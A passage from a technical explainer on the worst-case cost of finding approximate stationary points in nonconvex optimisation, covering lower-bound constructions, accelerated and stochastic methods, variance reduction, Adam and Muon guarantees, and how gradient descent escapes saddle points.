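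An algorithm could also guess at coordinates it has not yet found. For a deterministic algorithm, a resisting oracle prevents this by rotating the hidden directions so that they are perpendicular to every point queried so far. This takes 2T + 1 dimensions for a bound of T queries. A randomised algorithm's choices are unknown in advance, so Carmon and colleagues draw the rotation at random before the run. In d dimensions, a point at distance R from the origin typically has a component of about R/√d along any given hidden direction. If d is of order T²·log T, this component is too small to open a switch.

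### What a smoother loss makes possible

Improving on epsilon^(−2) requires assuming more about the loss, usually that its Hessian is rho-Lipschitz. *Convex Until Proven Guilty* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) uses this assumption to build a faster method that still queries only function values and gradients.

The method builds on accelerated gradient descent, which Nesterov introduced in 1983 and which adds momentum by carrying part of each step over into the next. On a function whose curvature is at least sigma everywhere, plain gradient descent needs about L/sigma steps to shrink the error by a constant factor, and the accelerated version needs about sqrt(L/sigma). Nonconvex functions have no positive lower limit on curvature. The method therefore supplies one. At the current point p it forms

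f(x) + alpha·‖x − p‖²,

which raises the curvature by 2·alpha in every direction, and runs accelerated gradient descent as though the result had curvature of at least alpha. At each iteration it checks whether the gradient is shrinking as fast as that assumption implies.

Suppose the check never fails and the run ends at a point y where the combined function has a gradient norm of at most epsilon/10. If the gradient of f at y is still longer than epsilon, the gradient of the added term must be at least 0.9·epsilon long, so y lies at least 0.45·epsilon/alpha from p. The combined function is no higher at y than at p, so f is lower at y than at p by at least alpha·‖y − p‖², or about epsilon²/(5·alpha).

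If the check fails, the run contains two points between which the combined function's curvature must somewhere fall below alpha. There, f has curvature of −alpha or less along the line through the two points. Either the run has already lowered f by alpha³/(64·rho²), or a step of length alpha/rho along that line, taken whichever way lowers f more, lowers it by at least alpha³/(12·rho²).

A large alpha makes each run short but reduces the gain when no negative curvature turns up. Setting alpha = 2·sqrt(rho·epsilon) balances the two cases, and each round then lowers f by at least epsilon^1.5/(10·sqrt(rho)). The cost has two factors:

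- The number of rounds is of order Delta·sqrt(rho)/epsilon^(3/2).
- Each round takes of order sqrt(L/alpha) gradients, which grows as epsilon^(−1/4), times a logarithm.

Multiplying them gives at most

20·Delta·L^(1/2)·rho^(1/4)·epsilon^(−7/4)·log(500·L·Delta/epsilon²)

gradients. The bound applies when epsilon is well below L²/rho. Above L²/rho, the tolerance sqrt(rho·epsilon) exceeds L, and gradient descent has the better guarantee.

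The lower exponent gives a smaller bound only at very small tolerances. With L = rho = 10, Delta = 1 and epsilon = 0.01, the formula gives about 6.3 million gradients, roughly thirty times the gradient descent bound of 200,000. With the same L, rho and Delta, the accelerated bound becomes the smaller one only when epsilon is below about 10⁻¹⁰. The accelerated method did better in experiments than in this comparison. On 1,000 randomly generated regression problems with 30 parameters, it needed fewer steps than gradient descent, although nonlinear conjugate gradient, an older method with no better guarantee than epsilon^(−2), was faster still. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the accelerated method again beat gradient descent by a wide margin and never detected negative curvature.

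If the third derivative is also Lipschitz, the same scheme can take longer steps along negative curvature. For at least one of the two opposite steps along a line, the odd-order terms of the Taylor expansion sum to zero or less, so only fourth-order errors limit the step length. The decrease from a negative-curvature step then scales as alpha² instead of alpha³. The best alpha is of order epsilon^(2/3), which gives about epsilon^(−4/3) rounds of epsilon^(−1/3) gradients each, or epsilon^(−5/3) in total, again up to a logarithmic factor.

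These are still first-order guarantees. The method exploits negative curvature when it encounters it, but stops immediately if it starts at a saddle point. Variants that also certify curvature require some extra computation.

Later work simplified the algorithms. Li and Lin removed the logarithm from the epsilon^(−7/4) bound with a version of accelerated gradient descent that restarts its momentum when the iterates have moved too far. Hermant and colleagues showed that Nesterov's momentum with randomly drawn parameters achieves epsilon^(−7/4) without restarts or checks. Their bound holds in expectation, after excluding a set of runs with arbitrarily small probability. If only the gradient is Lipschitz, their algorithm falls back to epsilon^(−2), the best rate the lower bound allows.

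Querying Hessians reduces the number of steps further. The cubic-regularised method of Nesterov and Polyak lowers f by order epsilon^(3/2)/sqrt(rho) per step, so it needs only about Delta·sqrt(rho)/epsilon^(3/2) steps. The switch function shows that this is optimal even among methods that query all derivatives. When the Hessian is rho-Lipschitz and L may be arbitrarily large, the shortest sigma is of order sqrt(epsilon/rho), and each coordinate uses about epsilon^(3/2)/sqrt(rho) of the gap. If the p-th derivative is Lipschitz, the same calculation gives an exponent of (p + 1)/p on 1/epsilon, and methods that query the first p derivatives attain it.

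But each step uses a Hessian, and estimating one from gradients takes about d gradients for a function of d parameters, so the method needs about d·epsilon^(−3/2) gradients in all. Ignoring constants, this is fewer than epsilon^(−2) only if d is below epsilon^(−1/2), which is 10 when epsilon = 0.01.

### How 2026 settled the exponents

For nine years, nobody knew whether methods limited to values and gradients could improve on the exponents 7/4 and 5/3. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) had proved lower bounds with exponents 12/7 for a Lipschitz Hessian and 8/5 for smoother functions. At epsilon = 0.01, the gaps correspond to factors of only about 1.2 and 1.4.

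*Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhou, June 2026) closed both gaps for deterministic methods by raising the lower bounds to 7/4 and 5/3. In the older construction, each coordinate of Nesterov's chain had an added nonconvex term that is flat at 0 and has its minimum at 1. The strength of this term both kept the gradient large and determined how fast the Hessian could change.

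Zhou replaces each coordinate with a block of M coordinates linked by a quadratic chain. A signal from the previous block enters at the first coordinate, and the nonconvex term depends only on a weighted sum over the second half of the block. An algorithm therefore needs about M/2 queries to carry the signal from the first coordinate to the second half, and only then can the next block receive it. Adjusting the weights in the sum changes the function's third derivatives with little effect on L, which the older chain did not allow.

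For a Lipschitz Hessian, the initial gap allows about Delta·sqrt(rho)/epsilon^(3/2) blocks, and M is about L^(1/2)/(rho·epsilon)^(1/4). These match the number of rounds and the number of gradients per round in the accelerated method. Each block in effect forces the algorithm to run one round, so the upper and lower bounds depend on L, rho, Delta and epsilon in the same way. The same count with a Lipschitz third derivative gives an exponent of 5/3 in 1/epsilon. Assuming that fourth or higher derivatives are also Lipschitz does not lower this exponent.

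An AI model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, found the construction. Zhou had first thought about the problem in 2019 but made little progress. In May 2026, Zhou gave the model the earlier literature and asked it for a lower-bound construction. After several rounds, it identified the block chain as the right direction. Zhou then checked the proofs and simplified several of them.

Zhou's proof still relies on a resisting oracle that adapts to the algorithm's queries, so it doesn't cover randomised algorithms. These need separate treatment because randomness can reduce the number of queries. Chewi, Bubeck and Salim showed that, for functions of one variable and an oracle that returns only gradients, deterministic methods need on the order of epsilon^(−2) queries and randomised ones epsilon^(−1).

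*Matching Lower Bounds for Randomized First-Order Methods in Hessian-Lipschitz Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proved that randomness does not improve the 7/4 exponent in high dimension. In its construction, each block amounts to a system of linear equations. The proof is difficult because an algorithm can query all the blocks in parallel from the start and might prepare for later ones. It can learn about a block's matrix early, but the right-hand side appears only after it has dealt with the previous block. Every eigenvalue of the matrix repeats many times, so early queries cover only a small part of each eigenspace, and the new right-hand side almost certainly points outside that part. The algorithm therefore still needs the full number of queries to solve the system, which gives the same per-round factor as before.

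Two more papers the same month dealt with smoother functions. Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026), in *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness*, proved an exponent of 3/2 + 1/(2p) for randomised methods when the gradient and the p-th derivative are Lipschitz. This equals 7/4 for p = 2, 5/3 for p = 3, and less for larger p. *Matching Randomized First-Order Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the eigenvalue construction, then raised the exponent to 5/3 for every finite p above 3. Colombo, an automated research system at Peking University that runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out nearly all the research for both of the group's papers.

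The table lists the resulting exponents for high-dimensional problems. The numbers leave out L, rho, Delta and all constants, so they are useful for comparing growth rates but not for predicting step counts.

| Lipschitz assumption | Each query returns | Optimal growth | At epsilon = 0.01 | Lower bound before 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient | gradient, or all derivatives | epsilon^(−2) | 10,000 | the same |
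| gradient and Hessian | value and gradient | epsilon^(−7/4) | 3,162 | epsilon^(−12/7), or 2,683 |
| gradient, Hessian and third derivative | value and gradient | epsilon^(−5/3), up to a logarithm | 2,154 | epsilon^(−8/5), or 1,585 |
| Hessian | value, gradient and Hessian | epsilon^(−3/2) | 1,000 | the same |
| third derivative | value and first three derivatives | epsilon^(−4/3) | 464 | the same |
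| gradient, with f convex | value and gradient | epsilon^(−1), up to a logarithm | 100 | the same |

The method behind the 5/3 upper bound uses function values as well as gradients. For deterministic methods that use only gradients, the best exponent under a Lipschitz third derivative is still unknown, but it lies between 5/3 and 7/4.

### How many dimensions the hard functions need

All the optimal rates in the table assume that the dimension may grow as epsilon shrinks. The proof of Zhou's deterministic bound uses a dimension of order epsilon^(−7/4), which is about 3,000 at epsilon = 0.01, ignoring constants. Any modern network has more parameters than that. The proofs of the randomised bounds use far larger dimensions. Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki use a dimension of order epsilon^(−5) for the 7/4 exponent, or about ten billion at the same epsilon. The hard functions in the second paper by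 Zhang and colleagues have up to about epsilon^(−47/3) parameters, or 10³¹ at that epsilon. Smaller dimensions may suffice.

Faster methods exist when there are few parameters. Gradient-flow trapping, which several groups have developed since 2020, searches for a region that a descending path cannot leave. Suppose a path starts at x and always moves straight against the gradient. As long as the gradient norm along it stays above epsilon, the loss falls by more than epsilon per unit of distance, so the path can reach a point y only if f(y) is below f(x) − epsilon·‖y − x‖. If f(y) is above this bound at every point y on the boundary of some region around x, the path cannot cross the boundary and must reach a point inside where the gradient norm is at most epsilon. The algorithm then divides the region, finds a part with the same property, and repeats.

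Such a path can be at most Delta/epsilon long, so any box that extends farther than that from x in every direction is initially a trap. The method queries points on boundaries, which have one dimension fewer than the region, and the number of queries grows as epsilon^(−(d−1)), up to logarithmic factors. In two dimensions this is epsilon^(−1), or 100 at epsilon = 0.01. In three dimensions it is epsilon^(−2), the same rate as gradient descent. In one dimension the boundary is only two points, and order log(1/epsilon) queries are enough.

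Trapping compares function values, but Zhou and colleagues also make it work with gradients alone. They estimate the difference in f between two points from gradients at random points on the segment between them. In two dimensions their randomised algorithm needs about epsilon^(−4/3) gradients, while deterministic methods with the same oracle need epsilon^(−2). This refuted Chewi, Bubeck and Salim's conjecture that randomness would no longer help in two dimensions.

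For dimensions in between, Zhou and colleagues combine trapping with descent steps. The search either encloses an approximate stationary point or finds a boundary point with a much lower loss and moves there. With a Lipschitz Hessian, the gradient-only version needs about d + d^(1/2)·epsilon^(−3/2) gradients, slightly more than existing methods, which need about d + d^(1/3)·epsilon^(−3/2). Ignoring constants, the bound for existing methods is lower than the dimension-free bound of epsilon^(−7/4) only if d is below epsilon^(−3/4), which is about 32 parameters at epsilon = 0.01. For a network with a million parameters, epsilon would have to be below 10⁻⁸.

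## How does gradient noise change the cost?

Training runs usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which replaces the exact gradient with the average gradient over a small random sample of data points, called a minibatch. Each step takes less computation but is noisy, and the worst-case number of steps needed to reach an epsilon-stationary point grows from order epsilon^(−2) to order epsilon^(−4).

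The standard theorems assume that the noisy gradient g at a point x is unbiased, meaning correct on average, and that its variance is bounded:

E‖g − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ sigma²,

where E denotes the average over the noise. This variance adds up the noise in all d coordinates, so it can be large even if each parameter's share is tiny. Averaging over b independently drawn data points divides it by b.

### The bound for stochastic gradient descent

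Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, extended the gradient descent argument to noisy gradients. On an L-smooth function, a step from x to x − eta·g satisfies

f(x − eta·g) ≤ f(x) − eta·∇f(x)·g + (L·eta²/2)·‖g‖².

Now average over the noise. Since g equals ∇f(x) on average, the middle term becomes −eta·‖∇f(x)‖². The average of ‖g‖² is at most ‖∇f(x)‖² + sigma². If eta is at most 1/L, the expected loss therefore falls by at least

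(eta/2)·‖∇f(x)‖² − (L·eta²/2)·sigma².

The first term is the progress that gradient descent would make, and the second is the damage from noise. The expected loss can fall by at most Delta over a run of T steps, so the expected squared gradient norm, averaged over the run, is at most

2·Delta/(eta·T) + L·eta·sigma².

With a fixed step size, only the first term shrinks as the run gets longer. The second is a floor, and it is a real one. On the function L·x²/2 with constant noise variance sigma², the squared gradient settles at an average of about L·eta·sigma²/2. Reaching a smaller gradient requires a smaller step size, which in turn requires more steps. Setting eta = epsilon²/(2·L·sigma²) makes the floor epsilon²/2, and the first term is also epsilon²/2 after

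T = 8·L·Delta·sigma²/epsilon⁴

steps. This choice is valid if epsilon² is at most 2·sigma². With L = 10, Delta = 1, sigma² = 1 and epsilon = 0.01, the step size is 0.000005 and the bound is 8 billion steps. With exact gradients, the step size was 0.1 and the bound was 200,000.

Larger minibatches reduce the number of steps but not the total number of per-example gradients. In this example, a batch of 20,000 allows a step size of 0.1 and needs 400,000 steps, which still requires 8 billion per-example gradients. Batches above that size increase the total.

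Papers define epsilon differently. Ghadimi and Lan use it to bound the squared gradient norm, so their rate of 1/epsilon² equals epsilon^(−4) here. Their step size depends on L, Delta and sigma, which users rarely know, but they show that overestimating L by a factor of up to √T does not change the order of the rate.

### A random iterate, on average

The theorem applies to an iterate drawn uniformly at random from the run. Averaged over both the noise and the draw, its squared gradient norm is at most epsilon². Some iterate must do at least as well, but finding it requires estimating gradient norms. Estimating one gradient to within 0.01 takes about sigma²/epsilon² = 10,000 samples, so checking every iterate would take far more samples than the run itself.

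A bound on the average squared gradient norm still allows some runs to end with a much larger one. By Markov's inequality, the squared norm exceeds 100 times its average bound with probability at most 1%. For the run of 8 billion steps, this guarantees a gradient norm of at most 0.1, rather than 0.01, with 99% probability. To guarantee 0.01 with the same probability, this argument requires 10,000 times as many steps, or 80 trillion. The number of steps it requires grows as one over the square of the permitted failure probability.

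Ghadimi and Lan improve on this by making several independent runs, drawing one iterate from each, and using fresh samples to pick the candidate with the smallest estimated gradient. The chance that all the runs fail halves with each extra run, so the main part of the gradient count grows only with the logarithm of one over the failure probability. With the constants in their theorem, eight runs give 99% reliability in the example using about 66 trillion gradients, which is hardly a saving. At 99.9%, their method needs about a ninetieth as many gradients as the Markov argument would.

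People who train models normally keep the last iterate, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The gradient norm can rise again late in a run, as it did in the earlier example near the saddle. Cutkosky and Orabona (2019), in *Momentum-Based Variance Reduction in Non-Convex SGD*, prove their bound for a random iterate but advise using the last one in practice because they "expect" it to perform equally well. That is a reasonable guess about typical runs, but a guarantee for the last iterate needs a separate proof.

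Noise can help a run leave a saddle, but a run that spends nearly all its time close to one still satisfies the guarantee, as it does with exact gradients.

### Why no method does better under these assumptions

*Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) proves that every method, including randomised ones, needs order L·Delta·sigma²/epsilon⁴ noisy gradients in the worst case. The proof starts from the chain function of Carmon and colleagues, in which an algorithm must find about L·Delta/epsilon² coordinates one at a time.

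The construction now uses an oracle that puts all its noise into the coordinate the algorithm would discover next. For that coordinate, the oracle returns zero with probability 1 − p and the true entry divided by p with probability p, which keeps the average correct. The true entry is of order epsilon, so the variance is of order epsilon²/p, and the bound sigma² allows p to be as small as about epsilon²/sigma². At that value of p, each discovery takes about sigma²/epsilon² queries. Spreading the same kind of noise over every coordinate would not work, because the variance would grow with the length of the chain.

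The number of noisy gradients needed is therefore the number of exact gradient steps multiplied by the number of samples needed to estimate one gradient. For convex functions, the corresponding numbers are added instead. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the example would need about 10,000 noisy gradients if f were convex and about a billion if it is not.

As with exact gradients, the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate. The explicit constant in the first version of the lower bound's proof is about one in 62 million, so with the example's numbers the bound rules out only methods that need fewer than about 16 gradients.

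### Variance reduction

SGD uses each noisy gradient for only one step. But the true gradient changes little between nearby points, so an old estimate remains useful if one can estimate the change with little computation. Variance-reduction methods do this by computing the gradient at both points with the same random sample z and taking the difference. If the noise is nearly the same at both points, it nearly cancels.

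The cancellation requires a stronger assumption called mean-squared smoothness:

E‖g(x, z) − g(y, z)‖² ≤ L̄²·‖x − y‖² for all x and y.

L-smoothness limits how fast the average gradient changes, whereas this condition limits how fast the gradients of individual samples change. The constant L̄ is at least as large as L.

*SPIDER* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2018) first estimates the gradient from a large batch. At each later step it draws a small batch, computes its gradients at the new and previous points, and adds the average difference to the running estimate. Steps have length at most epsilon/L̄, so the squared change in a sample's gradient is at most epsilon² on average.

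For sigma = 1 and epsilon = 0.01, the large batch has 20,000 samples, which gives an initial variance of epsilon²/2. Each small batch has 200 samples and adds a variance of at most epsilon²/200. After 100 steps the bound on the total variance reaches epsilon², so the method takes a new large batch. One cycle uses about 40,000 samples, compared with 2 million if every step used a large batch.

This lowers the rate to epsilon^(−3). Fang and colleagues prove a bound of 16·L̄·Delta·sigma/epsilon³ plus smaller terms, or about 160 million in the example. However, the bound is for reaching an expected gradient norm of at most 5·epsilon. Guaranteeing 0.01 therefore requires running the method with epsilon = 0.002, which raises the bound to 20 billion, compared with 8 billion for plain SGD. Even if L̄ is no larger than L, SPIDER's bound is smaller than SGD's only for target gradient norms below 0.004.

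Cutkosky and Orabona removed the large batches. Their method, STORM, keeps a running direction d_t and updates it with one new sample z_t per step:

d_t = g(x_t, z_t) + (1 − a)·(d_(t−1) − g(x_(t−1), z_t)).

With a = 1 this is SGD, and with a small a it is ordinary momentum plus a correction for the distance moved since the last step. The error in d_t shrinks by a fraction a at each step and gains a little new noise. The expected gradient norm falls as T^(−1/3), up to logarithms, which is the same epsilon^(−3) rate. The analysis assumes that the loss on every sample is L-smooth. In *Momentum-based variance-reduced proximal stochastic gradient method for composite nonconvex stochastic optimization*, Xu and Xu (2020) obtained the rate with mean-squared smoothness and one or a few samples per update, including for losses with a nonsmooth term.

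Arjevani and colleagues proved that epsilon^(−3) is optimal under mean-squared smoothness. Without that assumption, they showed, no method can improve on epsilon^(−4), even if it queries each sample more than once. They left open whether a method that queries each sample only once can reach epsilon^(−3). Cutkosky and Orabona observe that variance reduction has had limited practical success in nonconvex machine learning, and suggest that this may be partly because it needs huge batches and carefully tuned step sizes.

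### When the data set is finite

If the loss is an average over n data points, one can compute an exact gradient at a cost of n per-example gradients. Gradient descent then costs order n/epsilon². The finite-data version of SPIDER computes the full gradient once every √n steps and uses batches of √n in between, which brings the cost down to order

n + √n/epsilon².

For a million data points and the earlier values of L and Delta, gradient descent needs at most 200 billion per-example gradients to reach a gradient norm of 0.01. With the constants of Fang and colleagues, the bound for their method is about 20 billion. They also proved a lower bound of order √n/epsilon² when n is at most of order epsilon^(−4). Li and Li (2022), in *Simple and Optimal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, list a later lower bound of n + √n/epsilon², which matches the upper bound without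 restricting n. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Convex Finite-Sum Optimization under Individual Smoothness* that the rate remains optimal if every term is individually smooth.

Once n exceeds about sigma²/epsilon², which is 10,000 in the example, a full gradient is more precise than the method needs. A batch of about sigma²/epsilon² samples can replace it, so the amount of computation stops growing with the data set. The table leaves out all constants, including L, Delta and sigma.

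| What the method can rely on | Growth in per-example gradients | At epsilon = 0.01 and n = 10⁶ | Known to be optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| full gradient at every step | n·epsilon^(−2) | 10¹⁰ | no, if mean-squared smoothness holds |
| bounded variance | epsilon^(−4) | 10⁸ | yes |
| bounded variance and a Lipschitz Hessian | epsilon^(−3.5) | 10⁷ | open in 2019 |
| finite data and mean-squared smoothness | n + √n·epsilon^(−2) | 1.1 × 10⁷ | yes |
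| bounded variance and mean-squared smoothness | epsilon^(−3) | 10⁶ | yes |

### Growing curvature and heavy-tailed noise

Researchers have recently tried to relax the assumptions of L-smoothness and bounded variance and to cover the optimisers that people use in practice. All of these results still guarantee only first-order stationarity, which a saddle point satisfies.

Measurements on language models suggest that curvature increases with the gradient norm. A function is (L0, L1)-smooth if

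‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ (L0 + L1·‖∇f(x)‖)·‖x − y‖ whenever ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1/L1.

With L1 = 0, this is ordinary smoothness. The function e^x satisfies the condition with L0 = 0, although no finite L works for it on the whole line. The earlier example x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 also satisfies the condition with suitable constants, so we no longer have to confine it to a strip.

Noise is heavy-tailed if rare, very large errors make its variance infinite. Analyses then usually replace bounded variance with the assumption that E‖g − ∇f(x)‖^p ≤ sigma^p for some 1 < p ≤ 2, where g is the gradient estimate. Setting p = 2 gives bounded variance again. For smaller p, averaging removes noise more slowly, and estimating a gradient to within epsilon takes about (sigma/epsilon)^(p/(p−1)) samples. With sigma = 1 and epsilon = 0.01, that is 10,000 samples for p = 2 and a million for p = 1.5.

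Liang and Luo (2026), in *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points*, determined the optimal rate under both relaxed assumptions. To bring the expected Euclidean norm of the gradient at a random iterate down to epsilon takes order

(L0·Delta/epsilon² + L1·Delta/epsilon)·(1 + (sigma/epsilon)^(p/(p−1)))

noisy gradients. The growth is epsilon^(−4) for p = 2 and epsilon^(−5) for p = 1.5. The L1 term dominates only if L1 exceeds L0/epsilon, so growing curvature adds little to the cost at small tolerances. ChatGPT-5.5 Sol and ChatGPT-6 Astra helped to find the construction for the lower bound.

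SGD with large minibatches and normalised steps attains this rate. It divides the averaged gradient by its length, so every step has the same length, which prevents overshooting where the gradient and the curvature are both large. The stated constants are loose. For L0 = 10, L1 = 0, p = 2 and the usual values, they give about 33 trillion gradients, while the simple SGD bound gives 8 billion. Liang and Luo also report a 2025 result of Chezhegov and colleagues for clipped SGD, which shortens only gradients whose length is above a threshold. The result holds with probability 1 − delta and increases the number of gradients by at most a factor of log(1/delta), far less than the Markov argument would.

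For finite data sets, it is not enough to assume that each term is (L0, L1)-smooth. Liang and Luo take n copies of any smooth function h and add to each a steep linear term in an extra variable, chosen so that the linear terms cancel in the average. Every copy then has a large gradient everywhere, so it can have large curvature and still be (L0, L1)-smooth. The average is still h, which has the same curvature without the large gradient. Steeper linear terms allow h to be arbitrarily hard to optimise, so no finite dimension-free bound exists without a further assumption about how much the terms differ.

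### Adam and Muon

Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, keeps a running average of past gradients and divides each entry by an estimate of that entry's typical size. Pang (2026), in *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, proved the first guarantee for the plain version of Adam with heavy-tailed noise. The guarantee allows nonsmooth losses, whose gradients may not be small even near a minimum. For example, |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum, but gradients from the two sides cancel when averaged. Pang therefore uses "(rho, epsilon)-stationary" points, which have a small average gradient over some collection of nearby points, with rho governing how far the collection may spread. This rho is unrelated to the Hessian-Lipschitz constant.

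Adam's proven rate depends on p and is slower than the optimal rate even when the variance is bounded. The rate becomes optimal if one knows a suitable radius in advance and uses it to limit the updates.

*Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) also allows heavy-tailed noise, but measures the averaged gradient in the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This can exceed the Euclidean norm by a factor of up to √d, or 100,000 for a network with 10 billion parameters. The same epsilon can therefore be a much stricter requirement in this theorem than in one that uses the Euclidean norm.

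Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices. It averages past gradients into a matrix, then changes all of that matrix's singular values to 1. (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions.) In practice it does this approximately, with a few matrix multiplications known as Newton–Schulz iterations. Guarantees for Muon use several norms, including the Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean norm of the matrix's entries, and the nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the nuclear norm can be up to 64 times the Frobenius norm.

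*Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) covers Muon with Newton–Schulz iterations and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The expected Frobenius norm of the gradient falls as T^(−1/4), so reaching epsilon takes order epsilon^(−4) steps, as with SGD. The bound's dependence on dimension is better by a factor of √d than that of the best known bound for AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. Because this compares two upper bounds, it does not establish that Muon is faster. The paper leaves explaining Muon's advantages to future work.

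*Improved Convergence Rates of Muon Optimizer for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) assumes smoothness and bounded variance, and bounds the smallest expected Frobenius norm of the gradient over the run. With a constant batch size b, one term of the bound approaches 2·sigma·√(n/b), where n is a dimension of the weight matrix, as the run gets longer, so here too the batch size has to grow as the tolerance tightens. For n = 1,000 and sigma = 1, bringing this limit down to 0.01 takes a batch size of 40 million.

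*NuMuon* (2026) analyses a variant of Muon designed to produce compressible weight matrices. Besides smoothness and bounded variance, its theorem assumes that little of the gradient lies outside its k largest singular components. The proof bounds the sum of the gradient's k largest singular values, then uses the extra assumption to extend the bound to the full nuclear norm.

Most of these theorems bound an average or the best iterate, and for Muon it matters that they don't bound the last one. *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations* (2026) points out that Muon's updates do not automatically shrink near a stationary point, so the iterates may oscillate. The one-dimensional analogue on x²/2 moves a fixed distance eta towards zero at each step. Starting from eta/2, it alternates between −eta/2 and eta/2, and the gradient norm stays at eta/2 unless the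 step size shrinks.

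## Does plain gradient descent leave saddle points by itself?

Plain gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle, but it can take exponentially long to pass a series of them. A non-strict saddle can attract a whole region of starting points.

### Leaving a single strict saddle

Near a strict saddle, take an eigenvector of the Hessian with curvature −h, and let u be the distance from the saddle along it. The slope in that direction is about −h·u, so a gradient step of size eta turns u into (1 + eta·h)·u. Along a direction with positive curvature c, the distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − eta·c instead. To grow from u₀ to a distance R, the offset needs about

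log(R/u₀) / log(1 + eta·h)

steps, which is roughly log(R/u₀)/(eta·h) when eta·h is small.

The function x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 has a saddle at the origin with h = 1. If gradient descent starts at x = 0 and y = 10⁻⁸ with eta = 0.1, each step multiplies y by about 1.1 while y is small. The gradient norm is then almost equal to y, so it first exceeds 0.01 at step 145. Until then the loss falls by less than 0.00005, although the minimum is 0.25 below the starting loss. Even a rule that ends the run after 100 consecutive steps with a gradient norm below 0.01 would therefore end it near the saddle. Without this rule, the run gets close to the minimum at (0, 1) only at about step 214.

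Because the number of steps depends logarithmically on the offset, starting ten times closer to the saddle adds only 24 steps. The curvature matters much more, since with h = 0.01 the same millionfold growth would take about 13,800 steps. *Boundary Conditions for Linear Exit Time Gradient Trajectories Around Saddle Points* (2021) derives a similar result for strict saddles in general, using a first-order approximation of the path. A path that starts within a small distance r of the saddle leaves that neighbourhood in on the order of log(1/r) steps if its initial component along the directions of negative curvature is large enough.

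If y is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance of starting within 10⁻⁸ of zero is one in a hundred million, so long delays are rare when there is only one saddle.

### Why a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle

Lee and colleagues extended this local analysis to the whole space. Suppose that f is twice continuously differentiable and L-smooth, the step size is below 1/L, and the starting point comes from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Then gradient descent converges to a given strict saddle with probability zero.

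For a purely quadratic function, gradient descent converges to the saddle only if its starting point has no component along the directions of negative curvature. Such points form a subspace with fewer than d dimensions, like a line in the plane, so a random starting point has zero probability of lying in it.

For other functions, the proof uses the stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems. The theorem shows that the saddle has a neighbourhood where all the points from which gradient descent never leaves the neighbourhood lie on a curved surface with fewer than d dimensions. This surface has zero volume. Any run that converges to the saddle eventually stays in the neighbourhood, so it must be on the surface after some number of steps T. With a step size below 1/L, each gradient step has an inverse, which maps sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. For each T, the starting points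 that reach the surface after T steps therefore have zero volume. There are only countably many values of T, so the bad starting points together also have zero volume.

In the running example, the surface is the line y = 0. With eta = 0.1, a start at y = √11 (about 3.32) also ends at the saddle, because 1.1·y − 0.1·y³ is zero there, so the first step lands on y = 0. Starts on certain lines farther out also reach y = 0 eventually, but all these lines together cover no area.

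The first version of the theorem covered all strict saddles at once only if there were countably many, which excludes functions whose saddles form continuous curves or surfaces. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) removed this restriction. Its removal matters for neural networks. In deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, no stationary point is isolated, according to *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025). *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) extended the argument to other algorithms, including block coordinate descent, which updates one group of parameters at a time.

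*Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) drops the requirement of L-smoothness and proves that gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every constant step size, however large. The exceptions can occur, as the paper shows with a function that equals (x₁² − x₂²)/2 within distance 1 of the origin and (x₁² + x₂²)/2 beyond distance 2, with a smooth transition in between. With a step size of exactly 1, gradient descent moves from any point beyond distance 2 to the saddle at the origin in one step. The paper also proves that gradient descent avoids strict saddles when a slightly modified backtracking procedure chooses the step size during the run.

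The random start is essential. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, gives the example (w₁w₂ + 1)². If the two weights start at the same positive value and the steps are small enough, they stay equal and shrink towards the saddle at the origin. A tiny difference between them would grow and move the iterates away from the saddle.

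### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem rules out one kind of limit but does not guarantee that a limit exists, so it holds trivially if the iterates run off to infinity or keep moving without converging. Lee and colleagues give two sets of conditions, either of which ensures convergence. The first requires that the stationary points are isolated and that the points with loss below any given level form a bounded set. Neither holds for a ReLU network whose layers can be rescaled without changing the loss. The second requires that the iterates stay bounded and that the gradient near each stationary point is not too small compared with the remaining gap in the loss. Every analytic function satisfies this gradient condition. Even when the iterates converge, the limit is guaranteed to be a local minimum only if the function has no non-strict saddles.

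The theorem also does not bound the time needed to escape. The zero-volume set of starting points that never escape can be surrounded by a sizeable region from which gradient descent escapes only after an enormous number of steps. Whether this happens depends on how a run arrives at each saddle.

### How delays multiply from saddle to saddle

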